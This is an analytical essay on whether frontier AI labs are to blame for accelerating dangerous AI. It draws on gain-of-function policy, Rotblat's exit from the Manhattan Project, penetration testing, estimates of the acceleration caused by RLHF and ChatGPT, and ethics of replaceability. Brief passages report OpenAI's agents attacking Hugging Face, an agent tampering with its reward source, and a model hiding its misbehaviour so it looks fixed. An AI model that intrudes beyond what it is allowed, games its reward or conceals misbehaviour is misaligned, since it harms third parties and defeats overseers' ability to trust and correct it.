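In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and H5N1 samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review process for the research it funds.

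Reviewers from outside the funding agency now had to consider whether a project's benefits justified its risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls the last requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a virus would never have arisen outside the laboratory that made it, studying it protects nobody, and it can cause a pandemic only by escaping.

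Pathogen researchers can argue that a dangerous virus might evolve naturally. AI systems don't evolve naturally, so the closest equivalent is the argument that a rival company would build the same system anyway. Unlike a virus, however, a rival can sign an agreement or obey a law.

The review process caught very little. In seven years the department examined four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of another and rejected the last. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said that their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

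Part of the difficulty was that the rules applied to what officials could "reasonably" anticipate. Some scientists objected that nobody knows what an experiment will produce until someone does it. Epstein responds that a rule that applies only once the result is known comes too late to prevent anything. AI developers have the same problem, because they can't be certain what a model will be able to do before they train it. Such a rule also depends heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, so it was interpreting the rules for its own grant when it decided that neither the pause nor the later review covered that work. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make this decision, and he reports no definitive evidence on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or an animal.

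A new policy in 2024 widened the range of research under review and, to Epstein's surprise, dropped the No Blue Sky principle. In May 2025, an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this type. On 20 July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules with a ban on federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Borderline proposals go to an independent body, which must confirm that they fall outside the ban. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the new reviews.

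Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has criticised gain-of-function research for years, reads the US ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad and that the ban will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

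After fifteen years the United States has a firm rule, but it binds only those who take federal money. The policy encourages everyone else to follow similar procedures, and says that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. A similar rule for AI would miss almost the whole field, since investment and sales fund the frontier labs, and cutting off every research grant in the country would barely slow them down.

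### Why Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project

Many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team, wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and did not envisage dropping it on anyone, even the Germans.

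In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed, and in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* he explains that he already doubted whether his presence was justified, but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project long before, and he resigned and left before Christmas.

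Rotblat had joined for a reason that could turn out to be false, and he left when it did. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds at that point. The others kept working through Germany's surrender in May 1945 and up to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) called his work on the atomic bomb "traumatic" and asked why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason he heard was scientific curiosity, as they wanted to see whether the calculations were right and would debate how to use the bomb only afterwards. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but stayed because they worried about their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral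 qualms and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

The argument about Japan deserves more respect than the others, because it was a new justification and people could test it against the facts of the Pacific war. But it was not why these scientists had started work on the bomb. They would have kept working out of curiosity and ambition whatever Germany did.

Rotblat had little chance to persuade any of them. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a history blog about the Pugwash movement against nuclear weapons, quotes his account of a thick security dossier that made him out to be a spy. The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. AI researchers are freer to speak, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* showed. The secrecy at Los Alamos didn't keep the bomb from spreading. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who stayed, really was a spy and passed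 its secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

Germany had a bomb programme when the Manhattan Project began but had given it up by the time the American bomb was ready, and for much of the time in between, the project's scientists had no way of knowing this. AI companies can more easily tell that their rivals are real, because those rivals sell products that anyone can try. A lab that justifies its work by the race can still state in advance what would end that justification, such as an agreement among its rivals that outsiders can verify. Otherwise it may find another reason to continue, as most of Rotblat's colleagues did.

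A 2023 defence of acceleration credits John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb, with helping to prevent nuclear war by later promoting the doctrine that neither side would attack if both faced destruction. Deterrence may well have worked, but nuclear war was possible only because the bomb had been built, and decades without such a war are weak evidence that the risk was small.

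### Breaking in with permission

The same defence compares those who accelerate AI with "white hat" hackers, also called penetration testers. A company hires them to attack its systems and agrees with them beforehand which systems they may attack, when and by what means. If they break in, they report how they did it, so that the company can fix the weakness before a criminal finds it.

According to the argument, society learns in much the same way. People adapt to dangers they have seen and tend to ignore those they have only read about, so it is better to let them see weak AI misbehave before strong AI arrives. The essay illustrates this with a pendulum hanging between two buttons, one that wins a million dollars and one that ends the game with nothing. The pendulum is too heavy to push straight up to the winning button, so the player has to swing it back and forth, which brings it nearer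 to the losing button each time. A player who refuses to swing it early may shove it desperately just before time runs out.

The essay's real example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released for anyone to download and run. According to the essay, the release made people take deepfakes seriously and did more for AI safety than any theoretical argument had, at little risk. The essay claims that OpenAI, by contrast, encourages complacency by keeping its models closed and well behaved.

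Stable Diffusion is an odd example to group with penetration testing, though. Penetration testers work for the system's owner, who chose to take the risk and can call off the test. Artists didn't ask Stability AI to show them what a machine could do with their style, and nobody could withdraw the model once it was on thousands of computers. The essay counts this as an advantage because society then had to adapt, but leaving people no choice is close to the opposite of getting their permission.

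Another difference is that the hole in a company's software exists before the tester arrives, whereas a frontier lab builds the system whose weaknesses it then studies. The comparison suits lab staff who probe a finished model for dangerous abilities, but it can't justify making the model. It also suits the essay's most practical proposal, which is to give AI tools to penetration testers, who already have their clients' consent. The essay notes that trying the same tools on organisations chosen at random would be illegal. OpenAI's agents did more or less that to Hugging Face in 2026. Hugging Face presumably learned something about its defences, but that doesn't justify the intrusion.

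A reader of the essay pointed out that swinging the pendulum works well only for a player who can see the losing button and stop in time. Nobody knows at what level humans would lose control of AI, and the developers would all have to stop together just short of it.

### AI labs beside the three cases

Of the three cases, AI development least resembles penetration testing, the only one in which the people at risk can refuse. AI labs are most like the virologists of 2012, who estimated the risks of their own work and decided for themselves when to pause it. The labs also have commercial rivals, which gives them a better excuse to continue than the virologists had and makes them more tempted to believe it.

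| | Pathogen research | Manhattan Project | Penetration testing | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged the risk? | At first the researchers and their funders, later government reviewers | Government and military leaders, in secret | The owner of the system, with the tester | Mostly the labs, with some outside testing |
| Was the threat or rival real? | Natural pandemics are real, but nature might never have produced these strains | Germany was a real rival at first, but gave up well before the Allies knew | Yes, criminals look for the same weaknesses | Yes, several companies compete openly |
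| Could anyone contain the work? | Usually, but material has left secure laboratories by mistake | No, spies passed on the designs | Largely, within agreed limits | Partly, but OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company |
| Who consented? | Laboratory staff, but not the public | Neither the public nor the people bombed | The owner | Customers and investors, but not the public |
| What would have stopped it? | Loss of federal funding, though not for private work | For Rotblat, the end of the German threat; for most others, nothing before the bomb was ready | The end of the contract, or a word from the owner | A lab's own decision, since the White House accord is voluntary |

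## How much sooner does one organisation bring the danger?

The argument that rivals would build the same AI anyway is partly a claim about timing, and so is the complaint that safety researchers have used up time the world needed. Testing either claim requires an estimate of how much sooner the danger will arrive because of a particular piece of work. Several people have made such estimates since 2023, ranging from a few days to a few years.

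### A small push on an exponential curve

In February 2023 Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, and a pseudonymous co-author argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that small advances do more harm than they seem to, because progress compounds. In their graph of two exponential curves, the one raised slightly near the start reached lethal AI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments that the "small" increase on the graph represented a third to a half of the time remaining. Another commenter made the same point by calculating that a jump bringing AGI in 10 years instead of 15 must contain five years of progress. For a technology that doubles in capability every year, that is a 32-fold improvement.

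Shah proposed a simple way to estimate how much sooner one organisation brings the danger. If capabilities grow exponentially, it is the time the rest of the field would have needed to match the organisation's gain. Compounding does not increase this estimate, because capabilities compound at the same rate with or without the organisation's contribution.

The arithmetic supports his claim. Let *T* be the time capabilities take to double, and suppose an organisation multiplies them once by 1 + *g*. The field then reaches every later level *T* × log₂(1 + *g*) sooner. If *T* is 12 months, a 5% gain is about 0.07 of a doubling and brings the danger forward by 0.8 months, whether the gain comes in 2018 or in 2026. If the danger is ten doublings away, raising the growth rate by 5% has a much larger effect, bringing the danger forward by 5.7 months, from 120 months away to 114.3.

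The reply was that the essay's graph was only meant to illustrate compounding. It gave another example, a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year and is worth far more a decade later. The $2 billion would grow to about $12 billion in that time. But if the whole field's investment starts at, say, $200 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra money stays at 1% of the total, and the field stays about 20 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

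Faster growth also does harm by shortening the time researchers can use AI systems of any given level before stronger ones replace them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, that time halves. A one-off gain brings each level forward but leaves the time between levels unchanged.

### Gains that somebody else would have made

The figure of 0.8 months assumes that nobody else would have found the improvement. Suppose instead that rivals would have found it 18 months later. For 18 months the field is 5% ahead of where it would have been. The rivals' discovery would then have closed the gap, so the danger arrives after 119.2 months either way. In this model, a one-off gain does not change the danger date if others would have made the same gain before then.

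Shah's disagreement with the essay is therefore about effects that outlast the gain, such as new investment, new rivals and follow-on discoveries. A commenter on the essay listed the conditions under which there would be no such effects. Somebody else must be almost certain to make the gain eventually. Nobody may spend more on AI because of the impressive demonstrations in the meantime, or learn anything further from having better models for longer. The gain also must not be the last missing piece. The commenter's example of a harmless case was a button that instantly does half of the remaining research, then stops all research until the date when that half would otherwise have been finished.

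Real discoveries don't come with such a stop. Even the rivals' researchers are free to work on something else, because they no longer need to find the improvement themselves. It is harder to say how much this matters. Another commenter described unpublished work at AI Impacts on past advances in AI and other technologies, in which a large advance did not seem to change the percentage rate of later progress. The dataset was small and the group had done no rigorous statistics, so this is only weak evidence against the larger of the two effects.

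Exponential growth is also just the simplest assumption. AI now does some of the research that improves AI, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers it plausible that this will lead to accelerating growth. Growth accelerates if a given percentage improvement in AI software produces a larger percentage improvement in the research the software then does, and slows if it produces a smaller one. One participant in the 2023 exchange suspected that an early push might matter as much as the essay claimed if growth were "hyperbolic", meaning that it accelerates in this way.

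It would matter a great deal. In a simple version, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², where *C* is capability and *k* a constant), so capability grows without limit as a definite date approaches. Suppose that date is 120 months away and the danger arrives then.

| What the organisation does at the start | Danger comes sooner by, with steady doubling | Danger comes sooner by, with hyperbolic growth |
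|---|---|---|
| Makes a 5% gain that nobody else would make | 0.8 months | 5.7 months |
| Makes a 5% gain that others would make 18 months later | Nothing | 0.9 months |
| Makes growth 5% faster for good | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |

Shah's rule still works here. At the start of such a process, the field moves so slowly that it would need 5.7 months to make a 5% gain, so the gain brings the danger 5.7 months sooner. A year before the end, the same gain would bring it only 17 days sooner. But in such a process even a replaceable gain moves the danger date, because faster progress in the meantime produces further progress.

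Two models from late 2026 assume milder feedback. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), capability research speeds up as AI models improve, because they help with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works through an 18-month scenario that runs from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts. Over that period, research becomes ten times as fast for the same amount of computing, and 28 times as fast overall. With those numbers, an advance of a given size saves at least ten times as much time at the beginning of the period as at the end. The paper states that its figures are not estimates.

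Feedback from AI speeding up AI research matters less for the best-known past cases. AI did very little of this research in 2018, and if others would have matched a gain from that year by 2022, the gain was no longer putting the field ahead when the feedback began. A lab can't assume the same will be true of a gain it makes in 2026.

### What human-feedback research did

The longest argument over a real case concerns RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In the original 2017 experiments, researchers used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

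Paul Christiano recounts the history of RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had considered using artificial feedback from an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with feedback from real people instead. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team to apply the method to language models, and it finished its first project in 2019. After a follow-up paper under Christiano, some of the team began to put the results into OpenAI's products.

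In a footnote he added later, Christiano guesses "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top 10. He guesses that this work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

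He had two reasons for thinking the effect was small. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good answers written by people, worked nearly as well. And as RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that somebody would develop it for commercial reasons.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, disagreed with both. He was the reader who estimated that ChatGPT brought in $10 billion of extra investment, and he attributed most of its success to RLHF. He argued that other labs would have used the method if it had been an obvious commercial opportunity. But ChatGPT came a year and a half after GPT-3 by his count (in fact more than two years), and in that time the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up the same kind of training was Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

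Habryka and Christiano then tried to estimate how much sooner the $10 billion would bring AGI. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only one year. If progress were proportional to spending, a single year's increase would bring AGI one to two and a half weeks closer, so his lower figure presumably allows for diminishing returns.

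He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole brought the danger one to four weeks closer. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into building AGI and might have three to five times the effect of other AI spending, and he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race completely. He was also worried about the new competitors that ChatGPT's release brought in.

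Neither range comes from a measurement. A third participant doubted the starting figure and thought the major companies could use only about $50 billion that year. Ten billion dollars would then be a much larger share of the total, but it would also be harder to believe that one chatbot had produced it.

Christiano objected that if every important event in AI had an effect as large as Habryka claimed for ChatGPT, the effects would add up to far more than the investment to be explained. He later corrected himself, because when causes are independent, it is the squares of their effects that add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have shifted it by $10 billion. A large estimate for one product therefore doesn't rule out large estimates for others.

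There is a little evidence on the part of the disagreement that concerns engineering. Shortly before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-3.5. It trained the earlier one on written examples and highly rated answers, and the later one with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better. This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment in the dispute, but commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* noted that OpenAI may also have changed the training data or made other improvements. One of them had tested the earlier model in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day of its release.

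Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in February 2023 for its aggressive replies. He believed, relying on someone else's guess, that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and he concluded that the gap between the two methods determined whether a company could sell the product. Another commenter supported him on one point, arguing that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model will respond when thousands of users try to make it misbehave, which matters a lot to a large company.

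Both sides could be partly right. RLHF may have added little to the model's capabilities but made a company much more willing to release it. In that case, Christiano's estimate of a few days is too low, but the effect lasts only until somebody makes another method reliable enough. Christiano thought people would have noticed how good language models had become by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, less than four months after ChatGPT.

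### Who counts as somebody else

Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. This is a problem for the whole calculation, because Christiano's work may have been replaceable if he alone had stayed away, but less so if everyone with his concerns had.

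This is also the best reply to a researcher who calculates an effect of a few days. Miotti and his co-author warned that if every alignment researcher reasons this way, the small accelerations soon add up. If a hundred people each bring the danger four days closer, in ways that don't overlap, together they bring it more than a year closer. When researchers are replaceable, though, adding up their individual effects understates their joint effect. If two researchers would each have made the same discovery without the other, each has an effect of zero, even though the discovery would not have been made without at least one of them.

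Christiano himself thought that RLHF was the wrong thing to criticise. He wrote that the main argument that safety-minded people had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all.

A critique of Anthropic's founders made that argument in September 2025. Several of them had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team. Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish also worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which showed how models improve with more data, computing power and size. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any comparable earlier model. The critique's guess is that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

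Its evidence comes largely from the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. She reports that some researchers there wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new supercomputer at once, when doctoral students at MIT and Stanford considered ten a luxury. He wanted OpenAI to have a long lead and did not want to release the resulting model immediately. After GPT-3, Google's head of research urged his division to train one giant model, but the company's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao writes that Chinese companies and most American investors also waited until then.

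This is better evidence than the guesses about weeks, because it concerns what rivals actually did. They had the published method for more than two years and mostly didn't use it at full scale. That also counts against a claim by EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available models, that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done as soon as the paper came out. Hobbhahn and Räuker quote the claim in an essay on acceleration as a by-product of safety work. EleutherAI was planning to release a similar model, so it had an incentive to think that little damage remained to be done.

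Hao's account supports the critique less on another point. If Google and the investors acted only after ChatGPT came out, then GPT-3 did not start the race by itself. Amodei's group had also left OpenAI by then. The first Claude, which Anthropic trained in spring 2022 and kept for research, shows that a second organisation could build such a chatbot before ChatGPT's release. But many of the people who built it had come from OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what the rest of the field would have done.

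Bringing ChatGPT forward by a few years would bring the danger forward by less. One commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* guessed that making AI look a year more advanced brings powerful AI only about half a year closer, because better chips, trained people and new products also take time. If that ratio held over longer periods, releasing ChatGPT three years sooner would bring powerful AI a year and a half closer, which is still more than a hundred times Christiano's estimate of his own effect.

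The essay questioned whether the right comparison is between earlier and later versions of the same technology. It argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 committed the field to large general-purpose language models, when it could have continued with smaller specialised systems or with symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. If so, the critics' case against the people who scaled GPT is stronger than any estimate of how many months sooner the technology arrived would suggest, but nobody can test what would have happened otherwise.

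### Spillovers from other safety work

RLHF is unusual for safety research because companies could sell the result. Another commenter on the essay estimated the spillover from safety work in general by multiplying three guesses. The first is that safety researchers make up 1% to 10% of all AI researchers. The second is that when they choose projects without worrying about spillovers, they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would if they were trying to. The third is that speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good. Together these put the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. After some corrections, the commenter's final estimate was about 1%.

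Hobbhahn and Räuker provide a rough check on the first guess. They found 533 papers on AI safety from 2021, equal to between 1.1% and 1.5% of the 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning. But they note that safety researchers are especially interested in AGI and may therefore accelerate it more than their numbers suggest. For example, a safety researcher studying a large model might stumble on a more efficient way of training.

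Most of the disagreement is about the second guess. If safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as people who work on them directly, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit. The commenter had the impression that many in the field put the figure for good alignment work ten times higher than that. If so, the harm is at least as large as the benefit, and organisations should choose projects by how well they avoid spillovers.

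This worry often concerns interpretability research, which tries to explain the computations inside a model. The 2025 critique mentions that people could use this research to create more dangerous systems but doesn't describe anyone doing so. Its main objection is that OpenAI's promotion of the research made rapid scaling look manageable and attracted safety researchers to the field. Its author also thinks interpretability has made little progress, which, if true, would limit its usefulness for capabilities as well as safety.

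Evaluators, who test what a model can do, may find abilities that its developer missed. The nearest documented case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to work through a problem step by step. According to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known and labs began training models to reason this way. On that account, the whole field had overlooked a gain. But a commenter replied that the idea is obvious to anybody working on maths problems, and that it spread when models became good enough to benefit from it. If the commenter is right, earlier publicity would have made almost no difference.

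Tests that deliberately create a dangerous behaviour resemble capabilities research more as they get closer to the real danger. One reader of Christiano's post imagined Alice, who trains an agent that learns to tamper with the source of its own reward. She adds a penalty, and the tampering stops. Bob objects that a future system could learn harmless facts and combine them into a plan that the penalty doesn't catch. To answer him, Alice would probably have to build an agent that explores and plans better.

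For benchmarks, researchers can at least measure the overlap between safety and general capabilities. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that designers of new safety tests report how closely scores on them track general capabilities. When the correlation is high, a lab can improve its safety score by building a stronger model, and then present ordinary progress as safety work. The paper therefore recommends tests with a low correlation. But a high correlation doesn't prove that the test sped up AI development, because the lab might have built the same model without it.

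Researchers can also estimate how fast the whole field is improving. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* calculates, using figures its author calls very uncertain, that OpenAI could match GPT-3 with about 1/170 of the computation originally used. That is roughly 7.4 doublings of efficiency, so a group that made training 5% more efficient would have supplied about 1% of the improvement. Working out how much each group contributed is much harder, because it would require knowing which techniques each lab uses in secret, who found them first and how soon somebody else would have found them.

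A lab that knew all this about its own work would still need to know how much sooner that work brings protection, so that it could compare the two. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. For example, a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour can look like one that has stopped misbehaving. A lab may therefore be able to estimate how many weeks sooner its work brings the danger without knowing whether it brings protection any sooner.

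## Does it excuse an organisation that others would do the same?

Many people inside the labs believe, roughly, that their lab brings the danger no closer because its rivals would build the same systems by the same date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said the companies persist because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Carlsmith thinks that medical and economic benefits don't justify the present risk of developing superintelligence, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that somebody else will develop it anyway. If he is right, a lab that aims at superintelligence can justify doing so only if this excuse holds.

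### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support him and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post will go to a keener chemist who will do the research faster.

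A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to accept the job, because his family would have an income and the weapons would take longer to develop. People who say that a careful company should build advanced AI before a careless one does are making the same argument.

Williams thought the advice was wrong because it assumes what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. It would require George to abandon a conviction central to his life whenever someone else's plans made that the most useful thing to do. Williams saw this as an attack on George's integrity, because it treats his actions as only links between other people's projects and the results.

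The argument depends on a difference between doing harm and allowing it. People do harm when they cause it, and allow it when they fail to stop harm that nature or another person is causing. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), Philippa Foot described a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may leave a sixth person elsewhere to die, but may not run over someone stuck on the road. Most people agree, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

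James Rachels denied that the difference between killing and letting die matters in itself. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), he described two men who would each gain an inheritance if a young cousin died. The first drowns his cousin in the bath. The second goes in to do the same, but finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first. But he wanted the child dead and could have saved him with no effort. A lab that stopped training models would not want its rivals to cause a catastrophe, and it could not easily prevent one.

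### The second gunman

The same distinction explains why a killer can't excuse himself by saying that another gunman was ready to shoot. The victim would have died either way, but the man who fired killed him. Some critics of the labs apply this to AI. They say that if several people are planning to murder Bob, none of them may murder him first on the grounds of having worse aim.

Defenders of the labs reply that murder is the wrong comparison, since no lab is trying to kill anyone. They prefer to compare the labs to a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. This describes the labs' intentions better, but a surgeon usually has the patient's consent. The danger the labs are responding to also differs from a disease, because it comes from other developers, who might be persuaded to stop. Many of them say they are building AI only because the others are.

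Williams himself described a case in which he thought the consequences should probably decide what to do. Jim, a traveller, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots the other one. The villagers understand the offer and beg him to accept. A lab that could show it was lowering everyone's risk, and that the people at risk wanted it to go ahead, would be in much the same position as Jim. Labs have argued that they are lowering the risk, but they have never asked the public whether it wants them to go ahead.

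A rule against killing doesn't forbid every action that carries some chance of death. Drivers expose pedestrians to a small risk each day without wronging them. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan. Nobody would let a driver impose a risk that large on one pedestrian, so anyone who imposes even a small part of it on everyone can't defend it as an ordinary risk of modern life.

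### Taking a place or adding one

George's laboratory has only one vacancy, so if he takes the job, the keener chemist doesn't. The number of frontier AI companies isn't fixed, so a new lab may join the existing ones without displacing any of them.

Suppose four companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 18.5%. If a more careful company, with a 2% chance, replaces one of the four, the total falls to 16%. If it joins them instead, the total rises to 20.2%, even though it is the safest of the five. To offset the risk it adds, it would have to reduce each rival's chance from 5% to about 4.5%.

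OpenAI kept operating after some of its researchers left to found Anthropic. Anthropic took talented people from its rivals, which may have slowed them, and Carlsmith warns in a footnote that anyone who imagines a world without Anthropic must also imagine what its staff would be doing there. Some might be at OpenAI, making it faster or more careful, and others at universities or in government. "Somebody else would do it" can mean that a worse company would have taken the lab's place, which gives the lab something like George's excuse. It can also mean that the worse company is there anyway, in which case the lab needs to show that its presence improves how the others behave.

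### A hundred bandits and ten thousand beans

Jonathan Glover addressed this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He distinguished the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter from the claim that it changes nothing because somebody else would step in.

His best-known example concerns the first claim. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans, and each has plainly robbed someone. The following week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody. But together the bandits have still taken all ten thousand beans, and the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

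Glover answered that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. Each bandit in the second raid is responsible for a hundredth of a lost lunch a hundred times over, which adds up to one whole lunch, the same as in the first raid.

The same reasoning applies to small accelerations. Christiano guessed that his early work at OpenAI might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. Suppose the figure is four days and there is a 10% chance that such AI kills everyone as soon as it arrives. The average loss is then about ten hours of life per person. Nobody would notice losing ten hours, but across eight billion people the loss adds up to nearly nine million years. That is too much to dismiss, but it doesn't show that the work was wrong, because the same calculation must include the years of life that medical advances would save by arriving earlier.

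The bean example doesn't show that refusing makes a difference when somebody else would step in. If one bandit refuses to steal and a hundred-and-first bandit takes the same beans instead, the refusal saves no beans. In such cases Glover looked to side effects, such as the example that a refusal sets for other people. Anyone who thinks the refusal is right even without side effects needs a different principle.

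### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If the only thing that matters is the difference each of them made, neither did anything wrong, even though together they killed him.

Parfit concluded that an act which makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To identify whose acts belong to the set, he looked for the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. With the two gunmen, that group is both of them. Suppose five companies are each about to build a catastrophic AI system, and each would do so even if the other four did not. The group is then all five, and the others' willingness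 to build one does not remove any company from it.

But Parfit also believed that replaceability matters a great deal in deciding what to do. He imagined a hundred miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform that raises a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could leave to save ten other people alone while the remaining four rescue the miners. It would be a mistake for that person to stay on the grounds that a quarter share of a hundred lives is more than ten, because 110 people are saved if they leave and only 100 if they stay.

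The mine example creates a problem for a lab that defends itself by saying its rivals would build the same AI anyway. If they would, they would also deliver most of the same cures and economic growth, so the lab's researchers and money could do more good elsewhere, just as the fifth rescuer could. The lab can avoid this conclusion only by showing that it does something with its models that its rivals would not, and the most likely candidate is safety work.

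### When the others are careful too

Critics have warned that small accelerations add up when every safety group reasons the same way. Parfit's principle shows why this can be true even when each group's own effect is zero.

Suppose three companies entered the race because they fear AI, and two others don't share the fear. If one of the worried companies drops out, the other four still produce dangerous AI in 2032. If all three drop out, the remaining two take until 2034. Each of the three can correctly say that its own presence makes no difference to the date, but together they bring it forward by two years.

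Carlsmith considers a version of this objection in another footnote. The AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by competing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if none competed. Some decision theorists think people in this situation should follow the policy they would want everyone to follow, because people who reason alike tend to choose alike. On that view, Anthropic should perhaps stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers profess values and plans that would lead them to continue whatever anyone else did. Their choices are therefore not correlated with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could not expect them to hold back if it stopped.

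This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic should shut down alone, but it is a weaker reply to the worry about safety groups. The two unworried companies in the example would have continued regardless, and the other three still gave up two years. A lab can fairly cite rivals who would continue for their own reasons, but not rivals who are in the race for the same reason it is, because they may be citing it in return. This kind of circle is plausible, since OpenAI's founders distrusted Google and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to put safety first.

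It is also hard to know which rivals would do the same. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" inside the company about OpenAI and China, and that it helped people justify pushing ahead.

### What an employee answers for

A company decides whether to train a model and can sign an agreement with its rivals, while an employee usually decides only whether to contribute, and how. Whether the company should exist and whether someone should work there can therefore have different answers. An inspector may make a company less dangerous even if it ought not to exist, and some people who work at a company that does a lot of good may be able to do more elsewhere.

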